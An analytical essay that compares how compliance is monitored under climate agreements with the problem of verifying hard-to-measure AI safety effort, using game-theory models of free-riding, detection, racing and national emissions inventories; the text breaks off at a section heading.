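# Measuring compliance: countable emissions and hard-to-count AI safety effort

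## What it means to monitor compliance, and what there is to count

Monitoring compliance with an international agreement means finding out whether each party does what it promised. Climate agreements rely mainly on the tonnes of greenhouse gas that each country emits, which governments add up and outsiders can partly check. Since 2023, researchers have proposed agreements to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that people can no longer control. These proposals have no comparable unit for measuring this risk. Most of them use a substitute, either the amount of computing that goes into a model or the model's results on tests.

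### The temptation to free-ride

A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost, while the benefit, a slightly cooler planet, is spread over everyone. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride, enjoying the benefit of others' efforts while contributing less than its share. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimates the size of the problem with a small model in which the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, and the damage from warming is proportional to the whole world's emissions. If one more tonne does γ dollars of damage worldwide, a country with a share θ of the world economy suffers only θγ of it. A country that considers only its own welfare therefore stops cutting when the next tonne would cost more than θγ to cut. With ten equal countries, θ is one tenth, and each country makes a tenth of the cut that would be best for the ten together. For countries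 of unequal size, the average cut as a fraction of the best one is the sum of the squared shares, Σθ², which is about 12% for real economies. Treaties without penalties barely improve on this. In the model, only coalitions of two or three countries are stable, because each new member raises the effort required of all members, which increases the gain from leaving.

Safety effort on AI, meaning costly work or restraint by a developer or a state that lowers the chance of catastrophe, has much the same structure. A company that delays a product for more testing loses the revenue itself. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also cannot fully capture the benefit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a similar problem for states, each of which gains when the others restrict dangerous capabilities but would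 rather keep its own. A country that free-rides on climate saves money, but one that secretly breaks an AI agreement may also pull ahead of the rival that held back. States may therefore refuse to limit their own AI unless they can trust that others do the same, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise treats goodwill as too weak a basis, since some parties may see a strategic gain in cheating.

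Countries do not always give in to the temptation to free-ride, though. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds that countries' climate actions rise together over time, whereas under simple free-riding one country would do less as another did more. He argues that this is because countries learn from each other's policies whether a green transition is worthwhile. Blomquist and colleagues, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, note that a state with enough at stake may pay for AI safety whatever the others do. But both Melnick's mechanism and any threat to answer cheating with cheating require countries to see what the others are doing, a point that formal models of hidden effort make precise.

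### Measuring, reporting, verifying

The usual way to see what others do is monitoring, reporting and verification, in which a party measures its own conduct, reports it, and has others check the report. "Monitoring" is sometimes called "measurement", the older term in the climate negotiations. For climate, a government estimates its emissions from figures such as electricity generated and miles driven, sends the total to the United Nations, and answers questions from outside experts. In an AI version, a developer might log the computing used to train a model and report the total to a regulator, whose inspectors would compare it with the data centre's records.

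Treaties do not always include all three steps. Breidenich and Bodansky (2009) observe in *Measurement, Reporting and Verification in a Post-2012 Climate Agreement* that virtually every environmental treaty requires reports, but most do not provide for verifying them. Even under the Montreal Protocol, the successful treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, national reports are checked only if someone complains. Arms control treaties typically include on-site inspections because the parties have strong reasons to cheat. An AI agreement between rival powers looks closer to arms control in this respect.

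The climate regime added checks slowly. All parties to the 1992 UN climate convention (UNFCCC) had to report, but until 2007 there was no process for examining the reports of individual developing countries, according to the UNFCCC's *Handbook on Measurement, Reporting and Verification for Developing Country Parties* (2014). A system covering all countries came only with the Paris Agreement of 2015. This history could encourage designers of an AI agreement to start with reports and add checks later, if there is time.

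### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Parties can count what they spend, what the spending produces, or what changes in the world as a result. Evaluators of aid programmes call these inputs, outputs and outcomes, and the definitions in the OECD and Islamic Development Bank's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) are easy to apply to compliance monitoring.

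| | Climate: a home insulation programme | AI: a safeguard against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Public money, installers' hours | Researchers' time, computing |
| Output | Insulated homes | A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons |
| Outcome | Less fuel burned, so fewer tonnes emitted | A lower chance that someone causes mass deaths with the model's help |

Whoever does the work controls its outputs, but outcomes also depend on much else, such as a mild winter or a rise in fuel prices, so their causes are hard to identify. Breidenich and Bodansky give the example of a fuel efficiency standard for cars. Anyone can confirm that a government adopted the standard and that emissions from cars then fell, but nobody can know for certain how much of the fall the standard caused.

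Climate agreements can avoid much of this difficulty by counting a country's total emissions. The total reflects everything the country did, so parties can check it against a target without working out which policies reduced it. No instrument gives a similar total for the chance of an AI catastrophe. An AI agreement therefore has to count a proxy, a quantity that parties measure in place of the one that matters, and in practice this will be an input or an output.

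### Four tests for a quantity

Some proxies are much better than others. Four tests bring out the differences:

1. Can the parties count the quantity in common units, so that one party's figure means the same as another's?
2. Can an outsider check the figure without taking the party's word for it?
3. Does the quantity track the harm, so that less of one means less of the other?
4. Does it still track the harm once parties gain from reporting a better figure?

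Common units don't have to be physical, though physical units leave less room for dispute. For example, the secretariat of the treaty on trade in endangered species grades each country's legislation on a three-point scale. Breidenich and Bodansky accept this as measurement as long as experts can apply the scale objectively.

The question about rewards comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, to Marilyn Strathern. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) formalises the adage mathematically and distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the real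 goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. Which form applies depends on the gap between measure and goal. If that gap is occasionally enormous (a "long-tailed" distribution), the highest scores mostly come from cases where it is enormous, so selecting for high scores selects for the error. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) gives the everyday example of medical algorithms that optimise predictions of cost when the purpose was patients' health.

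This problem differs from lying because an inspector can catch a false report by finding the true figure, but a party can pass the inspection by truthfully reporting a figure it has improved without reducing the danger.

### Why tonnes do well

Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne from a Polish power station does nearly the same harm as a tonne from a Brazilian one. The damage term in Nordhaus's model adds up emissions from all countries. Other greenhouse gases are counted as an equivalent mass of carbon dioxide at agreed rates, though the right rate for a short-lived gas such as methane depends on how many years ahead one looks.

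Emissions also leave a physical trace. Most of the carbon comes from coal, oil or gas that somebody sold and probably paid tax on, and once the fuel is burned, the carbon is in the air, where instruments can detect it. National figures are still mostly calculated from indirect data and contain real errors, but outsiders can compare them with other evidence, which is what matters for monitoring.

Rewarding countries for lower emissions distorts this measure less than rewards distort most measures. Burning less coal to look good cuts emissions just as much as burning less out of conviction. But a country can still game the measure by closing a steel mill and importing the steel, which lowers its own figure and may leave global emissions about the same.

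None of this guarantees that an agreement works. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol had binding targets in tonnes, but it failed to stem global emissions, and the United States never ratified it.

### Why AI risk reduction does badly

The absence of an AI catastrophe is poor evidence that an agreement to prevent one is working. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1% and that an agreement halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 95% with the agreement and about 90% without it. After a decade, the record would most likely look the same whether the parties had halved the risk or done nothing.

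Experts also disagree about what causes the risk and how large it is. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) contrasts Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who regards AI as a potential threat to human existence, with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who dismissed such claims outright. Without an agreed account of the causes, different kinds of safety effort can't be converted to a common unit, as methane emissions can be converted to their carbon dioxide equivalent. Nobody can say, for example, how many researchers working on safeguards are worth a three-month delay.

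Most AI safety work takes place inside companies, on private computers, so outsiders can't measure it by sampling the air, as they can with emissions. They see what the companies publish, and Grey and Segerie warn of "safety washing", in which firms advertise commitments while cutting corners on tests. Even an honest company may struggle to state its own effort, because some safety work also makes models more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues note, and a party could count the same project as either safety or capabilities work.

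### Compute and evaluations

Two quantities are often used as substitutes. One is compute, the computing work done by AI chips. It is measured in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers create a model by training it, a long calculation that adjusts the model to fit large amounts of data. The largest training runs take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most proposals for AI treaties start from training compute, and that some would make permission to train a model depend on it. Compute is a practical choice because large training runs need many specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which makes it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase the paper takes from earlier work. Its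 link with harm is looser. More compute tends to give a more capable model, which can be more dangerous, but better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators might ask a model for help with a step in making a pathogen, or watch whether it deceives its user when it would benefit from doing so. Evaluations measure something much closer to the harm than a count of operations does, but they are a much less settled form of measurement. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of a question can shift results significantly, and that no one can foresee every dangerous ability worth testing for. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Rewarding good scores can also make them less reliable.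 If the test questions get into the training data, a model can score well on them without handling new cases any better.

### What writers on AI have taken from climate agreements

Climate is one of many precedents in this literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists civil aviation, particle physics, financial standards and arms control alongside the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. According to the Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, most experts who compare AI with climate would prefer something like the IPCC to a treaty. They usually mean a panel that follows the state of AI. For compliance, the better model may be the IPCC's less famous work on detailed methods for estimating emissions, which make countries' reports comparable.

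The same article treats the Paris Agreement as a warning, because countries that choose their own targets and face mainly political pressure to meet them can promise little and free-ride. Governments began negotiating on climate before the scientific consensus was strong, and Perlo thinks they should do the same on AI, since it took 21 annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, has the same structure as the climate regime, with a general convention first and specific protocols later. Grey and Segerie look instead to the Montreal Protocol, and credit its success to clear science, available substitutes for the banned chemicals and money for poorer countries. AI currently lacks at least the clear science.

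Perlo also points out that AI differs from climate because a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, control the most advanced AI, whereas almost every country emits. This could reduce free-riding. In Nordhaus's model, two equal countries would each make half the ideal effort without a treaty, while ten would each make a tenth. There would also be fewer countries to monitor. But each country in his model considers only its own welfare and gains nothing from being ahead of a rival, and the wish to be ahead may account for most of the temptation to free-ride between the United States and China.

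## Why effort that cannot be observed invites free-riding

A small model shows how strong the temptation to free-ride is and how much monitoring is needed to remove it. In each round, each of n parties can make an effort, giving up c to provide a benefit b to every party, itself included. A party loses by making the effort, because b is less than c, but the group gains, because c is less than nb. For example, if there are five parties, b = 1 and c = 3, and all five make the effort, each receives 5 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 2 per round. In an AI agreement, a round might be a year, and the effort might be a few months' delay for extra testing.

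If the parties play only once, nobody makes the effort. A party that holds back saves 3 and loses only the 1 that its own effort would have brought it, so it is better off by 2 whatever the other four do. Because this is true of every party, all five end up with nothing.

### How likely detection has to be

Repetition can change this. Suppose the parties cooperate until they detect a breach, and then all stop for good. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that a breach triggers this response, and let δ be the weight a party puts on the next round compared with the present one. At δ = 0.9, a gain next round is worth nine tenths of the same gain now. While cooperation lasts, each party gains nb − c per round, and all the future rounds together are worth δ(nb − c)/(1 − δ) to it today. A party that breaches gains c − b at once and loses that future with probability p. It therefore does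 better to comply if

c − b ≤ p · δ(nb − c)/(1 − δ).

With the numbers above and δ = 0.9, the future is worth 18 and a breach gains 2, so p must be at least 2/18, or about 0.11. Monitoring that missed eight out of nine breaches would still be good enough. At δ = 0.5, the future is worth only 2, so p must be 1 and the parties have to catch every breach.

The encouraging result for patient parties depends on the threat. The threat is credible in the narrow sense that stopping is each party's best reply once the others have stopped. However, the four innocent parties would lose as much from the collapse as the guilty one, so they may prefer to forgive. In an AI agreement, carrying out the threat would also make everyone less careful with a dangerous technology. A party that expects forgiveness will treat p as lower than the inspectors' success rate.

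### What lowers the weight on the future

Impatience is the obvious cause of a low δ. A company that may run out of money next year, or a government that may lose the next election, has less reason to protect later gains.

Slow detection has the same effect, because a round lasts until the others can react. For example, a party might give next year a weight of 0.9, but if the others can detect a breach only after some years, the cheater keeps its gains until then.

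| Years before a breach can come to light | δ per round | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.48 | More than 1, so impossible |

Finally, one party may get so far ahead that it no longer needs the others or fears their response. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that this happens to one of the parties, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the needed detection probability rises to about 0.39. This calculation assumes that cheating doesn't affect who gets ahead. If a breach helps a party win such a lead, 0.39 is too low, because the party gains more than c − b and may escape punishment even when the others catch it.

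### False alarms

Monitoring also makes mistakes in the other direction. Let q be the false alarm rate, here the chance that cooperation ends after a round in which everyone complied. False alarms do damage in two ways. They make cooperation less valuable, since it will break down sooner or later even among honest parties. They also weaken the reward for complying, since a compliant party may suffer the punishment anyway, and only the difference between p and q deters anyone. The condition becomes

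c − b ≤ (p − q) · δ(nb − c)/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

At δ = 0.9, a false alarm rate q of 0.05 raises the required detection probability p from 0.11 to about 0.21. For this choice of n, b and c, the condition simplifies to p ≥ 1/δ − 1 + 2q, so each extra percentage point of false alarms requires two more points of detection. If p equals q, the condition fails and the parties can't sustain any effort, however patient they are.

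The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of parties. If each of the five has an independent 5% risk of being falsely accused, the chance of at least one false accusation in a round is about 23%, and inspectors need to catch a cheater about 46% of the time. An inspection method that works between two countries may therefore be too error-prone for twenty, unless the response to an alarm is milder than total collapse.

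Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study a milder response for cartels, in which firms agree to limit production to keep the price high. Each firm would gain by secretly selling more. The firms see the market price but not one another's sales, so they can't tell whether a low price comes from cheating or weak demand. They can deter cheating by limiting production only while the price stays above a trigger level. When it falls below that level, they all produce freely for several periods before limiting production again. No firm cheats under this arrangement, so these price wars all result from weak demand. The firms must still carry them out, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

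The five parties could likewise suspend cooperation for ten rounds after an alarm instead of ending it. At δ = 0.9 and q = 0.05, this raises the value of cooperation to each party from 13.8 to about 15.5. But because the punishment is lighter, the needed detection probability rises from 0.21 to about 0.27. A suspension is also riskier for AI than for a cartel, because a price war costs the firms some profit, while ten careless years with advanced AI might include the catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent.

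### When only the joint result is visible

Free-riding can persist even if the parties ignore individual effort and judge the agreement by its overall result. Holmstrom (1982) analyses this case in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Border (2004) restates the problem in *Moral hazard in teams*: the members of a team need a pay scheme, but they can see only the team's total output, not one another's effort. If they divide the output among themselves, a member who works harder does all the extra work but receives only part of what it produces. For all of them to work as hard as is best for the team, each would have to receive the whole value of their own extra work, and the team can't pay that to everyone out of a single output. In the five-party example, one party's effort creates benefits worth 5, of which that party receives 1.

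Holmstrom's solution is a scheme that doesn't balance the budget, so the members sometimes receive less in total than they produced. Suppose the five parties can see the total, and each pays a fine of 3 whenever it falls short of five efforts. A party that holds back then saves 2 and pays 3, so all five comply without anyone knowing who did what. But the money has to leave the group. If the parties share the fines equally, each gets its 3 back and again gains by holding back. In a firm, an owner who does none of the work can keep the money, but sovereign states have nobody in that position. The scheme is also less reliable when the members dislike risk, according to Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*. He finds that a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one after a bad result, can work in more cases than any other contract that keeps the money inside the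 team, though governments would probably not sign one.

Group penalties also require a total that everyone can see. For AI, the joint result is a change in the chance of catastrophe, and, as in the earlier example of a halved risk, a decade without a catastrophe is poor evidence of such a change. Suppose carelessness raises the yearly chance from 1% to 2%. Ten years without a catastrophe then have a probability of about 90% if developers are careful and 82% if they are careless, a ratio of only about 1.1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should end up about 53% confident that the developers were careful. It would take roughly 227 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour "careful" by ten to one.

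In the repeated game, waiting for the outcome is like using an alarm that detects shirking with probability p = 0.02 and has a false alarm rate of q = 0.01. With that false alarm rate and δ = 0.9, p would have to be about 0.13 to sustain cooperation. There may also be little left to protect by the time this alarm goes off.

Smaller incidents could be far more informative, because there are more of them. If a careful developer averaged ten minor incidents a year and a careless one averaged twenty, and incidents occurred independently, a year with exactly ten would be about 20 times as likely for the careful developer. But this helps only if the minor incidents have the same causes as a catastrophe and developers report them, which careless developers have the least reason to do.

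### Rewarding the part that others can measure

An agreement could instead reward the part of safety effort that outsiders can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show how this can backfire. In one of their examples, critics of a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores expect teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the critics can be right, and a fixed salary can be better than a bonus for good scores.

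To prove this, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a contractor who renovates a house. He divides his effort between something the owner can measure, such as finishing on time, and something she can't, such as attention to detail. An hour of either is equally tiring, and the owner considers the job worthless if he neglects the unmeasured part entirely. If she offers any bonus for finishing on time, he loses some of it with each hour of unmeasured work, so he does none. With a fixed fee, he doesn't mind how he divides the hours he is willing to work anyway, so he can follow her wishes. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this may explain why contracts for commercial buildings, whose quality is easier to specify, often have clauses about delay, while those for home renovation rarely do.

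For AI, the result suggests caution about rewarding developers for, say, the number of known attacks that a model resists. Developers might move researchers to defending against those attacks and away from searching for dangers that nobody has yet described, even though that search may matter more. In some economic models, climate treaties have a similar gap because countries can contract on emissions but not on investment in clean technology.

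How serious the problem is depends on two assumptions. The first is that the two tasks compete for the same time. In a more general version of the model, if the first task is measured exactly and the second can't be measured at all, the best reward for the first is B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on each task, C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further work on the second task rises. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be smaller, possibly a penalty. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger. This might be the case for tests that force a developer to study its model closely.

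The model also relies on people doing some good work without a reward. AI developers probably do some safety work unrewarded, since a disaster would hurt them too. If a developer would do no unmeasured safety work anyway, rewarding the measured work cannot reduce it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that another way to encourage work that nobody can measure is to restrict the activities that compete with it. For AI, this would mean limiting capability work, for example by pausing the training of larger models, which would free researchers and computing for safety. (Models of how a laboratory divides its compute between capability and safety make this trade-off explicit.) This is a reason to prefer agreements on restraint, if restraint is easier to check than research. However, a developer could use the freed resources for something else, such as making its products cheaper.

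### When more information raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which better information can do harm, whereas all the results so far favour it. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

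The teams choose their safety levels once and can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues derive the risk of disaster when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give the following results for two teams.

| What the teams know | Risk at μ = 2, e = 1 | Risk at μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
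| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. A leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, which is just low enough that the team behind does not want to undercut it. If the two are nearly level, the leader takes hardly any precautions. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take large risks, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak.

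Armstrong and colleagues summarise their finding as more information bringing more danger, but they also note the exception shown in the right-hand column. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and cutting corners is an effective way to win. Having no information is always safest, but developers that constantly test their models are unlikely to be ignorant of their own capability.

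The teams learn about one another's capability, but no team sees another's precautions before choosing its own. In both lower rows of the table, the most capable team wins the race. The same team would win if everyone took complete precautions, and there would be no disaster. The teams cut corners only because they can't rely on each other not to. Evidence of a rival's safety level could help them avoid this, if they could also make an agreement and respond to breaches. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a possible way out, and warn that secrecy about capabilities could destroy the trust needed to reach them.

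In the model, adding teams usually increases the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn likewise find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that spreading the industry's resources over more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed.

### Later models of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so a team with a lower score can still win. They find that public information about capability is riskier than private information only when the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, public information tends to reduce the risk, because many rivals discover that they are far apart and compete less.

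In their historical examples, information about a rival could slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviets had only four, while it had 40. Better information might have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up. Hostility also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, a state that lags behind a moderately hostile competitor doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

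Emery-Xu and colleagues also extend their race model to include free-riding. In the basic model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. If the loser can also cause a disaster, each side receives only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. With full enmity, equal influence on the risk and no information about capability, precautions can fall by half.

An experiment gives some support to the idea that seeing a rival's lead can encourage carelessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced against an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe moves in each round. Their unsafe moves depended on how they had started, what the opponent did and their fear of falling behind, as well as their willingness to take risks. But setbacks harmed only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not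 test free-riding on a common danger.

Information about safety conduct works differently. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers that skip precautions move faster and win a larger share of the market, but risk being found out, in which case customers reject their product. Suppose that a careless developer is 50% faster than its careful rival and so gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. Leaving aside the cost of the precautions, a one-in-six chance of exposure cancels the advantage. The penalty arrives in the same round, so it also deters impatient developers. It works only if customers care about safety and can switch to another developer, which may not hold when the careless developer is a state.

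When a developer's promised safety effort is restraint, its capability shows whether it has complied, because a breach leaves it with a more capable model than it should have. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms in this position. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. The firms can both keep to speed g because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will race too. But if each sees the other's models only when they are deployed, after a delay L, a cheating firm can build up a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. If g is one half, a two-year delay gives it a lead worth a year of progress at top speed.

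How much this matters depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If the risk from racing, expressed as a constant yearly rate, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race however good the monitoring is. If it is at least (1 − g)α, they can hold back however slow the monitoring is, because racing isn't worth the danger even against a rival that keeps holding back and never retaliates. Between these thresholds, as long as the risk stays below (1 − g)α however far the firms get ahead, restraint fails if the monitoring delay exceeds some limit. Outside evaluators who could see models before deployment would shorten the delay. This assumes that both firms know the size of the risk. Real developers disagree about it, so one may think that monitoring could make restraint work while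 another sees no reason for restraint.

If firms distrust each other, faster monitoring can even make cooperation harder, up to a point. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with remarks from January 2026 in which the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer a pause if all their competitors paused too. In the paper's model, a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Each firm also fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. In one example, with time measured in years, each gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being a type that would stop. Even then, two willing firms can sustain a plan to stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. With faster news, each would rather keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, so the plan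 fails. Stopping first and counting on a willing rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay drops below about seven months.

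## Counting emissions: national inventories under the Paris Agreement

Governments calculate most of their countries' greenhouse gas emissions rather than measure them directly, because no country could put an instrument on every chimney, exhaust pipe and cow. They enter the results in a national inventory, which lists each year's emissions by source. All parties to the Paris Agreement have to follow the IPCC's 2006 guidelines for these calculations.

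### From coal to tonnes

For each source, the basic formula is

emissions = activity data × emission factor.

The activity data describe how much of something people did, such as how much coal they burned. The emission factor is the amount of gas that each unit of activity releases. Suppose a country's power stations burn coal containing 100,000 terajoules of energy in a year, which is nearly 4 million tonnes of coal. The IPCC's default factor for ordinary bituminous coal is 94.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, so the power stations emit

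100,000 × 94.6 = 9,460,000 tonnes, or 9.46 million tonnes.

This factor is reliable because it comes from chemistry. The coal contains about 25.8 tonnes of carbon per terajoule. Burning turns each carbon atom, of mass 12, into a carbon dioxide molecule of mass 44, so the coal emits about 25.8 × 44/12 = 94.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule. How a power station burns the coal hardly changes this figure, unless it captures the gas.

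The guidelines offer three tiers of methods. At Tier 1, a government uses default factors like the one above. At Tier 2, it uses factors specific to the country, such as the carbon content of coal from its own mines. At Tier 3, it uses detailed models or measurements at individual plants. Governments should use Tier 2 or 3 for their largest sources, but these tiers require more data and staff.

The choice of tier can also affect which policies are worth adopting. At Tier 1, a government multiplies its number of dairy cows by a standard amount of methane per cow. If it pays farmers to use a feed that makes cows produce less methane, real emissions fall but the inventory stays the same. The government gets credit only for having fewer cows, unless it first pays for a better method.

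Governments convert other gases to carbon dioxide equivalent by multiplying the tonnes of each gas by its global warming potential, which is the warming that a tonne of the gas causes over 100 years compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. Under the Paris rules the figure for methane is 28, so a leak of 10,000 tonnes of methane from the country's coal mines counts as 280,000 tonnes. Over 20 years the figure would be 84, and the same leak would count as 840,000 tonnes.

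### How accurate the total is

Governments also estimate the uncertainty of their figures, normally as a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value. If the amount of coal is uncertain by 2% and the emission factor by 5%, and the two errors are independent, the uncertainty of the emissions estimate is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4%. In the coal example, that is about half a million tonnes.

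If the methane figure were much less certain, with an uncertainty of 50%, or 140,000 tonnes, the uncertainty of the combined total of 9.74 million tonnes would still be about 5.4%, because the coal emissions are so much larger. A country whose emissions come mainly from fossil fuels can therefore know its total quite well even if its methane figures are poor. The total is less certain where cattle, rice fields or forests dominate.

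An inventory with an uncertainty of 5% can still be used to check a target that requires a 10% cut, because the target concerns the change between two years and many errors affect both years equally. If the emission factor for coal is 5% too low in every year, each year's figure for coal emissions is 5% too low, but the percentage change between years is exactly right.

A government can also calculate emissions from fuel in a second way. It can add up the coal, oil and gas that the country produced and imported, subtract exports and additions to stocks, and work out how much carbon dioxide the remainder would release. The result should roughly match the total calculated from the fuel reported as burned in power stations, factories and vehicles. To hide a large amount of coal, a government would have to falsify both sets of figures. If the coal was imported, the exporting country's records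 would also contradict the false figures.

### Forests and methane

Counting is much harder for forests. Trees absorb carbon dioxide as they grow and release it when they burn or rot, and an inventory should include only the part that people cause. Nobody can separate the human part from the natural part by measuring a forest, so governments use a shortcut from the IPCC guidelines and count all emissions and removals on "managed" land as human. Trees now grow faster partly because the air contains more carbon dioxide. On managed land, this extra growth counts as carbon removal by the country. In their global models, climate scientists treat it as natural and count only direct human effects such as clearing, logging and replanting.

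Suppose a country has 10 million hectares of managed forest, and the extra growth absorbs 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare each year. The country's net emissions are then 20 million tonnes a year lower in its inventory than in a global model, though neither figure is mistaken. Worldwide, national inventories add up to roughly 4 to 7 billion tonnes a year less than the models' estimates, a difference comparable to US emissions.

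This difference in definitions matters when people compare national reports with a global target. Scientists use the models' definition to calculate when the world must reach net zero, the point at which removals balance emissions. Under the inventories' definition, the world would reach net zero some years earlier, with the same amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Governments that added up inventories to judge their progress, without correcting for the difference, would think they were closer to the goal than they are.

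Governments can also game the shortcut, because each decides which of its forests count as managed. If the country in the example added 5 million hectares of remote forest with the same extra growth, its reported emissions would fall by another 10 million tonnes without any effect on the atmosphere. It should then recalculate earlier years in the same way, which would remove most of the apparent progress, and reviewers can check that it has done so.

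Methane causes a different problem, because a few faulty wells or pipelines can be responsible for most of the leakage, and a small sample will often miss them. If 990 of 1,000 gas sites leak 1 tonne a year and the other 10 leak 500 tonnes each, the true total is 5,990 tonnes. If inspectors measure 50 sites at random, there is about a 60% chance that they find none of the 10 large leaks. They would then set the emission factor at 1 tonne per site, and the inventory would show 1,000 tonnes, about a sixth of the real figure. Aircraft and satellites are better at finding such leaks.

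### From the 1992 convention to Article 13

Under the 1992 convention, industrialised countries had to file an inventory every year, while developing countries filed at long and irregular intervals. The Kyoto Protocol set targets only for the industrialised countries, and it gave reviewers more power over those countries than reviewers have had since. Reviewers could replace a government's poor estimate with a cautious one of their own, and a compliance committee could impose penalties. In April 2008 the committee suspended Greece from international emissions trading because of failings in its national system for preparing inventories. Greece improved the system and regained its trading rights that November.

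Penalties for excess emissions were less successful. A country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus another 30%, in the next period. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it would leave the protocol, and it never made up the shortfall. The committee had leverage over Greece because it could take away something Greece wanted to keep, but Canada lost little by leaving.

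The Paris Agreement applies to nearly everyone but has no penalties. Each country chooses its own target, known as a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Article 13 of the agreement sets up an "enhanced transparency framework", which has three stages:

1. **Biennial transparency report.** Every two years, a country reports its inventory and its progress towards its target. Developed countries also report the money and other help they have given to poorer ones.
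2. **Technical expert review.** A team of experts checks the report against the rules and publishes its findings.
3. **Facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress.** Other governments send written questions, and the country presents its report and answers them at a meeting.

Developing countries that lack capacity can claim flexibility on some points, such as reporting three gases instead of seven. The least developed countries and small island states can decide when to file.

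### What reviewers can do

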